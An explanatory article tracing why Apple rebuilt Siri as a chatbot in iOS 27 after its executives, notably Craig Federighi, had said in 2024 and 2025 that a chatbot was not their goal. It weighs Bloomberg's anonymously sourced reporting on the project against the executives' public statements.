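# Why Apple turned Siri into a chatbot after arguing against chatbots

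## Siri, chatbots and Apple Intelligence

Siri is the assistant that Apple builds into the iPhone, the Mac and most of its other devices. In June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, responded to people who had expected a chatbot from the company by telling two journalists, "That was never the goal, and it remains not our primary goal" (Ulanoff, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, 2025). On January 21, 2026 the news agency Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that Apple would turn Siri into its first AI chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026) gives the code name as Campos. On September 14, 2026 Apple released iOS 27, a new version of the iPhone's operating system, with a rebuilt assistant named Siri AI, which it offers for "open-ended questions", brainstorming and "natural,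 back-and-forth conversations". Either Apple changed its mind in those fifteen months, or "chatbot" had been used to mean more than one thing.

### How a voice assistant differs from a chatbot

Siri began as an app from a small company that grew out of the research institute SRI International. Apple bought the company and built Siri into the iPhone 4S, which went on sale on October 14, 2011. This version of Siri was a voice assistant, a program that carries out spoken commands. Apple (2011) said it could make calls, send texts and email, schedule meetings and reminders, take notes, search the internet, find local businesses and get directions.

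Such a program turns speech into text, matches the text to a kind of request it knows, picks out the details the request needs (a time, a name, a place), and passes them to the app or online service that does the job. In Apple's own examples, Siri treats "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?" as a question about the weather forecast, and for "Remind me to call Mom when I get home" it checks the address book to find out who Mom is. Siri relied on outside services for facts. The Kurzweil Library's *Apple intros new Siri ‘personal assistant’ for iPhone 4S* (2011) mentions weather feeds, reviews of local businesses and the question-answering engine WolframAlpha. It also cites the AI developer Ben Goertzel, who had tried Siri before Apple's version came out and thought it might be very useful for a very limited set of functions.

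Siri counted as AI even then. Meyer (2024) points out in *Apple needs to bring Siri in from the cold* that it uses machine learning to understand speech. But it could act on only a narrow range of requests, because Apple's engineers had to provide for each kind in advance. As late as January 2026, TechRepublic's *Apple Prepares Major Siri Upgrade to Add AI Chatbot Capabilities* (2026) described Siri as running on pre-programmed commands. This simplifies a little, since Apple had added some newer language technology in 2024.

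A chatbot answers open-ended requests in a continuing conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what text should come next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model receives whatever the user types, with no preset list of permitted requests, and composes a reply piece by piece. The program sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model can respond to the whole conversation, or as much of it as the model can process at once.

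Suppose someone wants help planning a Saturday dinner for six friends, two of them vegetarian and one allergic to nuts. A voice assistant of the 2011 kind could put the dinner in the calendar, set a reminder to shop on Friday, find a nearby grocer and text the guests. If the host asked what to cook, it could only search the web and show the results, because it had no command for choosing three courses that suit the guests. Nor could it then swap the main course for something that keeps overnight, because it had no menu to change. A chatbot proposes a menu, replaces the main course without changing the rest, continues to account for the allergy, and turns the result into a shopping list on the fourth or fifth turn.

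The chatbot has gaps too. Unless someone has connected it to the phone, it can't read the message in which a guest mentioned the nut allergy or set Friday's reminder. It can also give wrong answers, which could endanger that guest. Meyer warned in 2024 that Siri would take on ChatGPT's tendency to make things up with confidence.

The boundary between the two kinds of program was never quite sharp. From 2017 Siri could handle some follow-up questions. Apple's product page for the 2024 version gave an example in which the user asks for an alarm, switches to a ten-minute timer, and then says, "Actually, make that five." The exchange is somewhat conversational, but all of it serves a single command. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June 2026, it used an example much closer to the dinner party. The user gets a text about a potluck and brainstorms with Siri about what to bring, and a recipe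 ends up in the Notes app.

### AI without a conversation

In 2025 Apple's executives contrasted chatbots with integrated AI, which is built into existing apps and features so that users don't have to go somewhere separate to chat. Spoonauer (2025), in *Apple WWDC Interview*, gives the example of Live Translation in Messages. When a message arrives in a language the user doesn't speak, the app offers to translate it, so the user doesn't have to think up a question. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told Spoonauer that Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its generative AI features, "isn't a destination for us".

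A feature of this sort may well use a large language model, as a chatbot does. It differs from a chatbot in how people access the technology.

A product can be both a chatbot and integrated, because "chatbot" describes how a program behaves and "integrated" describes where people find it. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Apple planned to embed the Siri chatbot deeply in its operating systems, and that users would open it with the same spoken word and side button as before. In June 2025, Federighi had complained about "going off to some chat experience in order to get things done", a complaint that fits a separate app like ChatGPT better than a more talkative Siri.

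### What Apple Intelligence contained in June 2024

Apple announced Apple Intelligence on June 10, 2024 at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), its annual event for presenting new software. Apple (2024) described a long list of features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Most were small, and most were inside apps that people already had.

Many Apple Intelligence features dealt with text. Writing Tools could proofread a passage, rewrite it in another tone, or summarize it as a paragraph, a list or a table, and they worked nearly everywhere a user could type. The Mail app would show a summary of each message in place of its first lines, put urgent messages at the top and suggest replies. The lock screen would show summaries of long or stacked notifications, such as those from a busy group chat. The Notes and Phone apps gained tools to record, transcribe and summarize audio.

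Apple Intelligence also included Image Playground, which generated images on the device in one of three styles (animation, illustration or sketch), and Genmoji, which made a new emoji from a typed description. In the Photos app, users could search by describing what they were looking for, remove a stray object from the background, or type a description to get a short film made from their own pictures.

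The Siri upgrade had two parts. The first improved the existing assistant. Users could type to Siri as well as talk, and it coped better when they stumbled over their words, kept track of context from one request to the next, and could answer thousands of questions about how to use Apple's products. The second part was the personalized Siri, which Apple mostly described in the future tense, though one picture caption claimed that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions". This Siri would take those actions inside apps. It would also understand what was on the screen, so a user who received a friend's new address could say "Add this address to his contact card." And it would draw on the user's own information. If asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", it would find the flight in the user's messages or email and check it against live tracking data. Apple postponed the personalized Siri in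 March 2025, and Federighi told Ulanoff that June that it was "the piece that we have not delivered, yet".

Most of the computing was to happen on the device. For requests that needed larger models, Apple had built Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that process the user's data without storing it or exposing it to Apple. Outside experts can inspect the servers' software. The features were free, but at first they required an iPhone 15 Pro, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later, set to US English.

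The list also included another company's chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, to which Siri could pass some questions. When Siri determined that ChatGPT would help, it asked the user for permission, sent the question along with any documents or photos the user had agreed to share, and presented the answer itself. Users didn't need a ChatGPT account. If they didn't connect one, Apple hid their IP address and OpenAI agreed not to store their requests. If they did, ChatGPT's data policies applied. ChatGPT could also draft text from scratch in Writing Tools and make images to go with it.

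Android Authority cited building a meal plan around particular ingredients as a request suited to the hand-off, and Saturday's dinner is similar. Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's model would have written the menu. Finding the guest's message about nuts required the personalized Siri, which Apple had not finished.

### The executives

Tim Cook became Apple's chief executive in 2011 and held the post while the company announced, delayed and rebuilt the new Siri. He became executive chairman on September 1, 2026, under a plan that Apple (2026) had published in April. John Ternus, until then the head of hardware engineering, took over as chief executive the same day, two weeks before iOS 27 came out.

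Craig Federighi, Apple's senior vice president of software engineering, gave most of the company's public explanations of its AI work and has overseen more of that work since December 2025. Greg Joswiak, senior vice president of worldwide marketing, joined him in the June 2025 interviews.

The other three ran the AI and Siri teams at different times. John Giannandrea joined in 2018 and led machine learning and AI strategy until December 1, 2025, when Apple (2025) announced that he was stepping down and would retire the following spring. In the same announcement, Apple named Amar Subramanya vice president of AI. He reports to Federighi and is responsible for the Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple Intelligence. Subramanya came from Microsoft. Before that, he spent sixteen years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the assistant based on Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

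Mike Rockwell, the vice president of Siri engineering, previously led development of Apple's Vision Pro headset and has run the rebuilding of Siri since March 2025, according to Rechsteiner's *Bericht* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026) cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that he is seriously considering stepping down.

### Timeline

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
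- June 10, 2024: Apple announced Apple Intelligence, including the personalized Siri and the hand-off to ChatGPT.
- September 9, 2024: Apple (2024) announced that the first features would arrive the following month.
- October 28, 2024: Apple released those features with iOS 18.1.
- December 2024: The ChatGPT hand-off reached users with iOS 18.2.
- March 2025: Apple postponed the personalized Siri. Rockwell took charge of Siri.
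- June 9, 2025: Federighi told the WWDC audience that the Siri work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", as Fortune (2025) reported. The interviews in which he played down a chatbot followed shortly afterwards.
- December 1, 2025: Apple announced Giannandrea's departure and Subramanya's arrival.
- January 2026: Apple and Google announced that Apple's next foundation models would draw on Google's Gemini models. On January 21 Bloomberg published its report on Campos.
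- April 2026: Apple named Ternus as its next chief executive.
- June 8, 2026: Apple announced Siri AI at WWDC and opened it to developers for testing.
- September 1, 2026: Ternus succeeded Cook.
- September 14, 2026: Apple released iOS 27, the public debut of Siri AI according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). It came out as a beta, in English first, and Apple added more languages on October 26.

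## What Bloomberg reported about Campos

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, wrote in his report on Campos that Apple would follow the next Siri with a chatbot before the end of the year. The public had known for nine days that Google's models would power that Siri. Liedtke's *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google,’* (2026) had covered the partnership for the Associated Press on January 12. The Star's *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026) reprints Gurman's article in full.

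### The plan

Gurman described two new versions of Siri. Apple intended to release one within a few months, as part of iOS 26.4. It would look like the existing Siri, search the web better, and include the personalized features promised in June 2024. Apple would first show the other, Campos, at WWDC in June and release it in September with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. Campos would replace the Siri interface with a chatbot that accepts speech and typing. Gurman expected few other large changes in those systems, since Apple was concentrating on performance and bugs.

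| | Siri in iOS 26.4 | Campos |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Existing Siri | Chatbot |
| Model | Apple Foundation Models version 10 | Apple Foundation Models version 11 |
| Size or level | 1.2 trillion parameters | Comparable to Google's Gemini 3 |
| Servers | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Possibly Google's |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their number indicates a model's size, but not how well it answers. Gurman gave no count for version 11. Both versions carry Apple's name, although Gurman reported that Google developed the technology.

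Campos would search the web, write text, generate images, summarize information and analyze uploaded files, as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini chatbot do. It would also search the user's own files, songs, calendar events and messages. According to Gurman, Campos could look at open windows and act on what it found there, unlike other companies' chatbots on Apple devices. It could also place a call, set a timer or open the camera. For the Saturday dinner with six friends, one assistant could write the menu and find the guest's message about nuts.

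Apple would build Campos into its main apps, including those for mail, music, podcasts, TV and photos, as well as Xcode, its software for programmers. A user might ask Siri to find a photo from a description, then to crop it or change its colors. In the email app, the user might ask Siri to write to a friend about upcoming plans in the calendar. Gurman thought Campos might let Apple drop Spotlight, its tool for searching a device.

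Apple had not yet decided how much Campos should remember. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations and personal details from them, but Apple was considering tightly limiting Campos's memory to protect privacy. Apple was also discussing with Google whether to run Campos on Google's servers, which use AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs). Gurman called this a potential policy shift. The iOS 26.4 version would still use Apple's own Private Cloud Compute.

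The design let Apple swap the underlying models later, so it would not have to stay with Google. Apple had also tested Campos with Chinese models, which Gurman took as a sign that it meant to offer the feature in China, where Apple Intelligence was not yet available.

Apple was testing the chatbot internally as a separate Siri app, much like the ChatGPT app, but did not plan to release that app to customers. Although Siri would become a chatbot, the plan was consistent with Federighi's June 2025 argument that users should not have to go somewhere else to chat.

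### Plans and motives

Gurman's sources were "people familiar with the plan", who asked him not to name them because the plans were private. He did not say how many there were, whether they worked at Apple, or whether they had shown him any documents. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

He explicitly cited these people when he wrote that Apple would embed Campos in its operating systems in place of the current Siri interface, and that the chatbot would arrive later in the year than the iOS 26.4 update. He gave no source for most of the details about features, models and servers. They probably came from the same people or others like them, since outsiders would hardly know that Apple called macOS 27 "Fizz". The same is probably true of Gurman's figure of roughly $1 billion a year for the Google deal, since the two companies disclosed no financial details when they announced the partnership,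 according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

Gurman's explanation of why Apple acted has weaker support. He wrote that Apple "risked falling further behind rivals without its own chatbot". He noted that Samsung, Google and several Chinese phone makers had already built conversational AI into their systems, and that ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users. He also described Campos as central to Apple's turnaround plan. He attributed none of this to anyone at Apple, named or unnamed. His explanation is an experienced reporter's reading of the market and may well be correct, but it doesn't show that Apple's executives acted for that reason.

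OpenAI had hired several dozen Apple engineers, and Gurman wrote that this annoyed Apple's leaders and raised concerns about OpenAI as a threat to the business. He listed it among the pressures on Apple but did not report that it was the deciding factor.

Gurman called the plan a "strategic shift" for a company that had long played down conversational AI, but he did not attribute that judgment to his sources. The only Apple executive he quoted was Federighi, from the June 2025 interview in which Federighi had argued against a chatbot. Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri*, a post by the blogger John Gruber, pointed out that Bloomberg had not linked to that interview, though Bloomberg added a link by the next morning. Gruber welcomed what he called the "180° turn on chatbots" and thought it inevitable. He went back to old ChatGPT conversations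 almost every day, and Siri did not let him do that.

### When the change began

The plan leaked on January 21, so Apple must have settled on it earlier. It had been working on a conversational Siri for more than a year.

Apple began experimenting within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 the New York Times reported that Apple engineers, including some from the Siri team, were testing ways to generate language "every week", according to MacRumors' *Apple Engineers Reportedly Working on ChatGPT-Like AI Despite Siri Design Flaws* (2023). A year later, The Star's *Apple will revamp Siri to catch up to its chatbot competitors* (2024) traced Apple's largest reorganization in more than a decade to the realization that new technology had overtaken Siri. Siri often misunderstood questions, while ChatGPT could interpret "What about New York?" as a request for another forecast when it followed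 a question about the weather in San Francisco.

A Bloomberg report from November 2024 closely resembles the one on Campos. The Star's *Apple readies more conversational Siri in bid to catch up in AI* (2024) cites Bloomberg's sources, who described a Siri built on more advanced large language models and capable of back-and-forth conversation. Silicon UK's *Apple Developing ‘LLM Siri’ AI For 2026*, also citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple was testing it as a separate app and intended it to eventually replace the existing Siri interface. If these sources were right, Apple was already building a conversational Siri seven months before Federighi told interviewers that a chatbot had never been the goal. He may not have thought of that Siri as a chatbot, and the sources called it only "more conversational".

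By May 2025, some Apple executives were pushing to make Siri a true competitor to ChatGPT, according to coverage of Bloomberg's reporting collected in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* on the blog mjtsai (2025). They considered the company's internal chatbot "on par" with recent versions of ChatGPT. That August, citing people aware of a staff meeting, Gurman reported that Federighi had promised employees "a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned" for Siri.

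On September 26, 2025, Bloomberg revealed an internal Apple app code-named Veritas. Apple's AI division used it to quickly evaluate new Siri features, such as searching a person's songs and emails or editing photos, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Builds a ChatGPT-Like App to Help Test the Revamped Siri* (2025). Heise online's *Apple's chatbot app* reported that Veritas ran on a new code base called Linwood, which combined Apple's own models and could incorporate models from other companies.

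Engadget's *Apple reportedly made a ChatGPT-clone to test Siri's new capabilities* quotes Bloomberg's statement that Apple also used Veritas to "gather feedback on whether the chatbot format has value." Apple was therefore considering a chatbot but had probably not committed to one. The app alone is weak evidence of Apple's intentions, because typing requests and reading replies is a convenient way to test any assistant, including one that will never look like a chatbot.

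Another internal app, Enchanté, bears less directly on Siri. Filipe Esposito of Macworld reported that Apple staff had been using it since November 2025. Cassinelli's *Inside Enchanté, Apple’s AI chatbot for employee productivity* quotes his description of it as a ChatGPT-like assistant for ideas, development and proofreading. Employees could give it documents to analyze, and it offered Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. An internal memo, which 9to5Mac cites from Macworld's report, described the app as both a test platform and a help with everyday work. Engineers, designers, marketing staff and company leaders used it. Apple evidently thought a chatbot would be useful to its staff, but many companies give their staff chatbots without planning to sell one.

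In June 2026, Rockwell told reporters on the record that his team had built a version of Siri "last year" that made incremental additions to the old one, but chose another design that called for much larger changes, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. This puts the decision to rebuild Siri in 2025 or soon after. But Rockwell was explaining a delay, and did not say when Apple chose a chat interface.

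Apple seems to have decided on a separate app even later. Gurman reported in January that customers would not get one. On May 28, Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) listed a chatbot-style app among the changes Apple planned to announce. In June, Federighi said Apple had gone "back and forth" on how people should return to earlier chats, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all*. Either Apple changed its plan during the spring or Gurman's sources in January did not know the full plan.

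Apple most likely committed to a chatbot interface between late September 2025 and January 2026, but the earlier date depends on a single phrase about Veritas. A dated product plan showing the interface, minutes of the meeting that approved it, or a direct answer from Federighi or Rockwell about the month would establish when Apple decided. Apple and Google finalized their contract in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Apple's Google-Powered Siri Overhaul Set for February Debut* (2026), but that doesn't date the decision, because Apple also needed Google's technology for the iOS 26.4 version of Siri, which was not a chatbot.

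### The doubters

Several accounts from inside Apple describe resistance to chatbots, and most concern John Giannandrea, the head of AI until December 2025. The best known is *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover*, which Wayne Ma of The Information published in April 2025. After ChatGPT came out, Giannandrea did not believe that chatbots would add enough value for users, according to the summary in heise online's *Siri chaos*. He thought at first that better training and more web data could fix Siri's problems.

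A month later, Bloomberg gave a similar account, quoted in bzamayo's *Giannandrea Downplays The Significance Of AI Chatbots*. Giannandrea had argued internally that OpenAI, Meta and Google posed little urgent threat. Colleagues said he still believed in May 2025 that people wanted an assistant mainly to control their devices. The blogger had some sympathy with him, arguing that on a device with a screen, users would rather have the system guide them than have to think up what to type.

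PhoneArena's *Apple's incorrect assumption about the public and AI chatbots* cites Gurman's report that software and marketing executives at Apple also saw limited consumer interest in chatbots. Bloomberg's May 2025 article traced part of this attitude to Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, who, according to a former colleague, "just didn't believe in customers going to try to find things." In the mid-2010s, Apple's designers vetoed a search bar at the top of the iPhone's home screen. A chatbot, like a search bar, starts with an empty box and relies on people to know what they want from it.

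Ma's article also supports a less philosophical explanation for the delay. Siri's leaders could not settle on the technology. They considered a small model on the phone for simple tasks and a large one in the cloud for harder ones, nicknamed Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. Then they chose one large model for everything, and later changed direction several more times. Some staff left in frustration. According to 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*, more than half a dozen former employees of Giannandrea's group blamed poor leadership, and they singled out Robby Walker, a manager in the group, as lacking ambition and unwilling to take risks. With these problems, the team might have failed to produce a good chatbot even if its chief had badly wanted one.

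The half-dozen former employees spoke about leadership and execution, and one former employee described the two-model plan. Neither number shows how many people had heard Giannandrea dismiss chatbots.

### The change of leadership

Giannandrea lost his responsibilities in stages. In March 2025 Cook gave Siri to Rockwell, having "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to develop products, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025). According to Fortune, news came in April that Apple would also move its robotics team from Giannandrea's group to John Ternus's hardware division.

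On the eve of WWDC in June 2026, Gurman published an account of how this began. Around the start of 2025, with the Siri upgrade close to being delayed, senior executives, including Giannandrea, met without Cook to work out what to recommend to him. Federighi was the most prominent voice, and Rockwell offered to take on Siri, according to 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup*. Rockwell expected to run all of Apple's AI work, but Federighi wanted Rockwell to report to him and run only Siri. Rockwell hesitated because he felt Federighi did not see AI as important, but then accepted, according to AppleInsider's *One fateful meeting in 2025*. Cook became unusually involved in the AI plans and urged Federighi and others to take the technology more seriously.

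Giannandrea left his post in December 2025. Apple said he was stepping down and would stay on for a while as an adviser, but Gurman wrote in the Campos report that Apple had relieved him of his role. Subramanya took over the foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. The rest of Giannandrea's organization went to the executives Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue.

Apple removed Giannandrea, who doubted chatbots, before it built one, but the complaint that Bloomberg attributed to Cook was about Giannandrea's ability to deliver products, not his opinion of chatbots. Federighi was already in charge of Siri in June 2025, when he told journalists that a chatbot had never been the goal. The new managers probably made it easier for Apple to finish a conversational Siri. On this evidence, they did not arrive with a plan to turn it into a chatbot, although Rockwell had wanted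 a far more capable Siri for a decade.

### The report of January 25

Four days after the Campos report, Gurman returned to the subject in his newsletter, Power On, which Parekh quotes at length in *AI*. Gurman now expected Apple to present the iOS 26.4 version of Siri in the second half of February and release it in March or early April. He wrote that Campos would have a new architecture as well as a new interface. Thurrott's *Gurman Details Schedule for Siri’s Transformation* (2026) took this to mean Apple was rebuilding the assistant from scratch.

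The newsletter reports that Federighi effectively took control of Apple's AI direction in early 2025, well before the December announcement. It also reports that he had concluded Apple would do better, at least for the time being, with Google as a partner than with its own models alone. That explains why Apple chose Google, but not why it turned Siri into a chatbot. A Siri without a chat interface could also have run on Google's models, and Apple was about to release one.

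More surprisingly, Gurman reported that Apple had abandoned plans for separate chatbot-style features inside Safari, TV, Health, Music and Podcasts, and now intended to build the new Siri into its core apps instead. 9to5Mac's *Apple planning to ‘deeply’ integrate Gemini-backed Siri into multiple core apps* connected the change with Giannandrea's departure. Gurman gave no date for the earlier plans, but if he was right, Apple had considered several small chatbots before it settled on one large one, which makes it hard to believe that the company rejected chatbots outright until the end of 2025.

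The January 25 newsletter and the January 21 report also conflict over World Knowledge Answers, a planned feature that would answer questions by summarizing and citing web pages. In the report, Gurman wrote that both new versions of Siri would include it. In the newsletter, he wrote that Apple had scaled the project back. This time he described it as a project built on Apple's internal models to compete directly with ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity.

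Both statements could be true. Apple might have dropped the larger project and its homegrown models but kept web answers in Siri, now using Gemini. Gurman wrote that Gemini had replaced technology from Giannandrea's time in the coming Siri updates. Alternatively, one source may have had out-of-date information, making its statement wrong. Either way, readers could not tell from the feature's name alone how much of the original project would reach users.

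On January 30, Gurman again reported that Apple planned two new versions of Siri, in an article about at least four more AI researchers and a senior Siri executive leaving Apple, according to MacRumors' *Apple Still Preparing Two New Versions of Siri as Some Employees Leave* (2026).

### What unnamed insiders can establish

Gurman's sources were right about the main point. Apple announced a conversational Siri in June 2026 and released it in September, and Rockwell confirmed that his team had rebuilt the assistant from the ground up. Insiders are usually right about whether a project exists, what it is called and what a test version can do, because they see these things at work. A product launch also soon exposes reporting errors on these points. Documents make such reports more reliable. Macworld had a memo about Enchanté, and Bloomberg based its May 2026 pictures of the new Siri partly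 on information it had viewed itself.

Forecasts are less reliable, because Apple can change its plans after they leak. In November 2024, Bloomberg expected Apple to announce a conversational Siri as early as 2025 and release it perhaps in spring 2026. Apple announced it in June 2026 and released it that September.

Denials from management also deserve caution. In the summer of 2025, after reports that Apple might sideline its own models, leaders reportedly dismissed the idea bluntly at an emergency staff meeting. iClarified's *Apple Overhauls AI Strategy With Google Partnership and Two New Siri Upgrades* (2026) mentions the meeting in its summary of Gurman's newsletter, which described how Apple had since turned to Google.

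There was less evidence about Campos in January than the number of articles suggests. Reuters, in the text that appears as LexisNexis' *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in chatbot*, relayed Bloomberg's report and added that Apple had not immediately responded. Most other coverage was also based on Gurman's reporting. The evidence for Giannandrea's doubts is somewhat stronger because The Information and Bloomberg each published an account of them. The commentator M.G. Siegler, whom mjtsai quotes, thought that these two accounts and a New York Times article together gave enough data points to work out what had gone wrong with Apple's AI. That is reasonable if the three drew on different people, but their agreement means much less if the same few unhappy employees spoke to all of them.

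In September 2025, Gurman had called it a mistake for Apple to keep Veritas from the public, according to *Apple finally has an AI chatbot but you can't use it* (Oreskovic, 2025). His facts about Campos held up well, but his remark that Apple risked falling behind without a chatbot deserves more caution because he had been urging Apple to release one.

Motives are the hardest thing to learn from unnamed sources. Former employees can describe the arguments they heard before they left, though some may want to blame a manager they disliked. An engineer on the Siri team could accurately describe the interface, model and release date but still have to guess what persuaded Federighi or Cook.

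## Apple's public arguments against a chatbot

Unlike Bloomberg's sources, Apple's executives spoke about AI under their own names. They revealed very little for the first year and a half after ChatGPT's release. In October 2024, Federighi argued against building a chatbot, and in June 2025 he and Joswiak made the case at more length.

### Statements from 2023 and 2024

Tim Cook did not mention AI in his opening remarks on Apple's quarterly earnings call on May 4, 2023. When an analyst asked how generative AI would fit into the company's products, he replied that "we don't comment on product roadmaps", according to VentureBeat. He also said on the call that it was "very important to be deliberate and thoughtful", Business Insider reported. The next month, on the television program Good Morning America, he said of ChatGPT, "Of course I use it," and that Apple was "looking at" it "closely",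 according to Fortune (2023).

Jones (2023), in *Tim Cook keeps giving the same answer about Apple's generative AI plans*, found that Cook gave almost the same answer on the earnings calls of August and November 2023. Both times he called AI and machine learning "integral to virtually every product" and mentioned the Apple Watch's heart readings and its fall and car crash detection. In November he said of generative AI that "obviously we have work going on" but declined to give details. He neither argued against chatbots nor promised one. His examples were all integrated AI, though, since the watch can get help after a crash without the user starting a chat.

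By June 2024 Apple had an alternative to chatbots in Apple Intelligence, which it presented as a "personal intelligence system" that combined generative models with the device's information about its owner (Apple, 2024). Gruber's essay on the announcement, *WWDC 2024* (Daring Fireball, 2024), opens with Steve Jobs's attempt to buy the file-syncing company Dropbox in 2009, when he told its founders that they had "a feature, not a product". Apple's executives took a similar view of generative AI.

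Federighi and Cook also explained why Apple had brought in ChatGPT. In an interview on the day of the announcement, Federighi said Apple wanted to "start with the best" and eventually let users "bring a model of their choice", perhaps Google's Gemini (Miller, 2024, *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini*). Cook told The Washington Post that he liked some of OpenAI's privacy measures and thought the company was the best at the time (MacStories, *Interview Roundup*).

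That October, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked Federighi why Apple's AI features were arriving so slowly. He said ChatGPT was the wrong comparison, because Apple had not set out to build "another chatbot bolted on the side". According to 9to5Mac's *Why the Apple Intelligence delays?*, he said chatbots had "some fantastic uses" but most were "products that don't know you at all". He thought the real power was in "intelligence that understands you".

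### The interviews of June 2025

Spoonauer of Tom's Guide and Ulanoff of TechRadar interviewed Federighi and Joswiak together shortly after the WWDC keynote on June 9, 2025. Federighi told them that a chatbot had never been the goal. Ulanoff quotes him as saying that Apple wanted AI that "meets you where you are".

The interviewers also asked about people who talk to ChatGPT or Gemini by voice for life advice, or even instead of seeing a therapist. Federighi called the therapist use "a reasonable thing to do", according to Spoonauer. He acknowledged that many people found chatbots a powerful way to gather their thoughts and brainstorm, and said "these are great things". He doubted they were the most important thing for Apple to work on. "Time will tell where we go there," he said, but it was "not the main thing we've set out to do at this time".

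On June 10, Stern questioned the same two executives for the Journal in *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025). Federighi again described an experience that was "not a bolted-on chatbot on the side", and later said that "our goal again, is not to create another chatbot". When Stern said she mostly used competitors' AI products, Federighi compared AI to the internet. He said that nobody had complained to Apple that it lacked its own Amazon, web search or streaming cat videos, that the internet had room for many companies, and that Apple had done well by making it easier to use. He hoped Siri would become "maybe ultimately indispensable", but he saw no problem if people used something else for other tasks.

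Just before that comparison, one of the two men, probably Joswiak, said that there was "no destination" and "no app called Apple Intelligence", and that Apple gave people access to a chatbot through ChatGPT instead. The transcript puts this remark and the comparison together as a single answer from Federighi. AppleInsider, whose writer had watched the clip, attributes the remark to Joswiak and says Federighi then took the point further. Joswiak had also told Spoonauer, in similar words, that Apple Intelligence wasn't a destination.

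### What Federighi said about a "chat experience"

Federighi's most quoted remark from these interviews exists in several versions. Bloomberg quoted it in the Campos report and credited Tom's Guide, but the phrase "chat experience" is not in Spoonauer's June 2025 article. It is in Ulanoff's article about the same conversation. Spoonauer quoted the remark himself a year later, in *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

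| Source | On going to a chat | On building a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanoff, June 2025 | "not that you're going off to some chat experience" | "this wasn't about just building a chatbot" |
| Bloomberg in Daring Fireball, January 2026 | Apple didn't want to send users "off into some chat experience" | Paraphrase only |
| Tom's Guide, June 2026 | "Apple didn't want to send users off into some chat experience" | "this wasn't about us building a chatbot" |

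The 2026 version places "Apple didn't want to send users" inside the quotation marks, but those were Bloomberg's own words. Federighi is unlikely to have said "Apple" in an answer that otherwise uses "we". Spoonauer or an editor may have copied the sentence from Bloomberg. All three versions include "some chat experience in order to get things done", so that phrase is safe to quote.

The difference in the last column matters more, because a chatbot could still have been part of Apple Intelligence if it "wasn't about just building a chatbot", while "wasn't about us building a chatbot" sounds like a refusal. Ulanoff's wording is more likely to be accurate, because he published it soon after the interview and it fits what Federighi said next, that a chatbot was "not our primary goal". Bloomberg's paraphrase, that releasing a chatbot was never the company's goal, left out "primary". Anyone who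 read only Bloomberg in January 2026 would have seen a sharper reversal than the original words support.

### The argument in full

Neither executive set out the whole argument in one place. Their answers from 2024 and 2025 amount to this:

1. People want AI to help them with what they are already doing, in the apps where they do it.
2. A separate chat takes them away from the task.
3. Apple's advantage is its access to the device's apps and to the owner's personal data.
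4. People who want a chatbot can use ChatGPT through Siri.
5. Apple therefore does not need to build one.

The argument is reasonable for many phone tasks. Someone who receives a message in Portuguese could copy it into a chatbot, ask for a translation, and then do the same for the reply. Live Translation removes those steps, and it also helps people who would never have thought of asking. Spoonauer describes another iOS 26 feature that identifies an object on the screen and lets the user buy it on Etsy. Doing this by describing the object to a chatbot would be tedious.

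Integrated AI works best when the material is already on the screen, the task takes one step, and the user can see at a glance whether the result is right. Errors are also easier to contain in these cases. Cook told The Washington Post that his confidence that Apple Intelligence would never make things up was "short of 100 percent". A user who doubts an email summary can read the email, but a chatbot's answer to a general question often comes with nothing on the screen to check it against.

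### Whether people want to leave for a chat

A month before Federighi's interviews, Apple's head of services, Eddy Cue, gave sworn testimony that fits badly with the first premise. On May 7, 2025, he testified in the antitrust case against Google that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen in April for the first time in about 22 years. He attributed the drop to people using Perplexity and ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). If he was right, people were already leaving an app built into the iPhone to ask a chatbot. Daring Fireball's *Eddy Cue, on the Stand in U.S. v. Google Trial* (2025) reports that he expected AI search services to replace ordinary search engines eventually and planned to offer them in Safari, though probably not as the default.

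The technology analyst Evans (2025) pointed out that Google pays Apple $20 billion a year and that the court might end the arrangement, so it suited Apple for Cue to show that Google already had competition. Google responded that its traffic from Apple devices had not fallen. Cue's statement and Google's could both be true if some people had moved from Safari to Google's own app. Cue could see the number of searches, but he inferred the cause.

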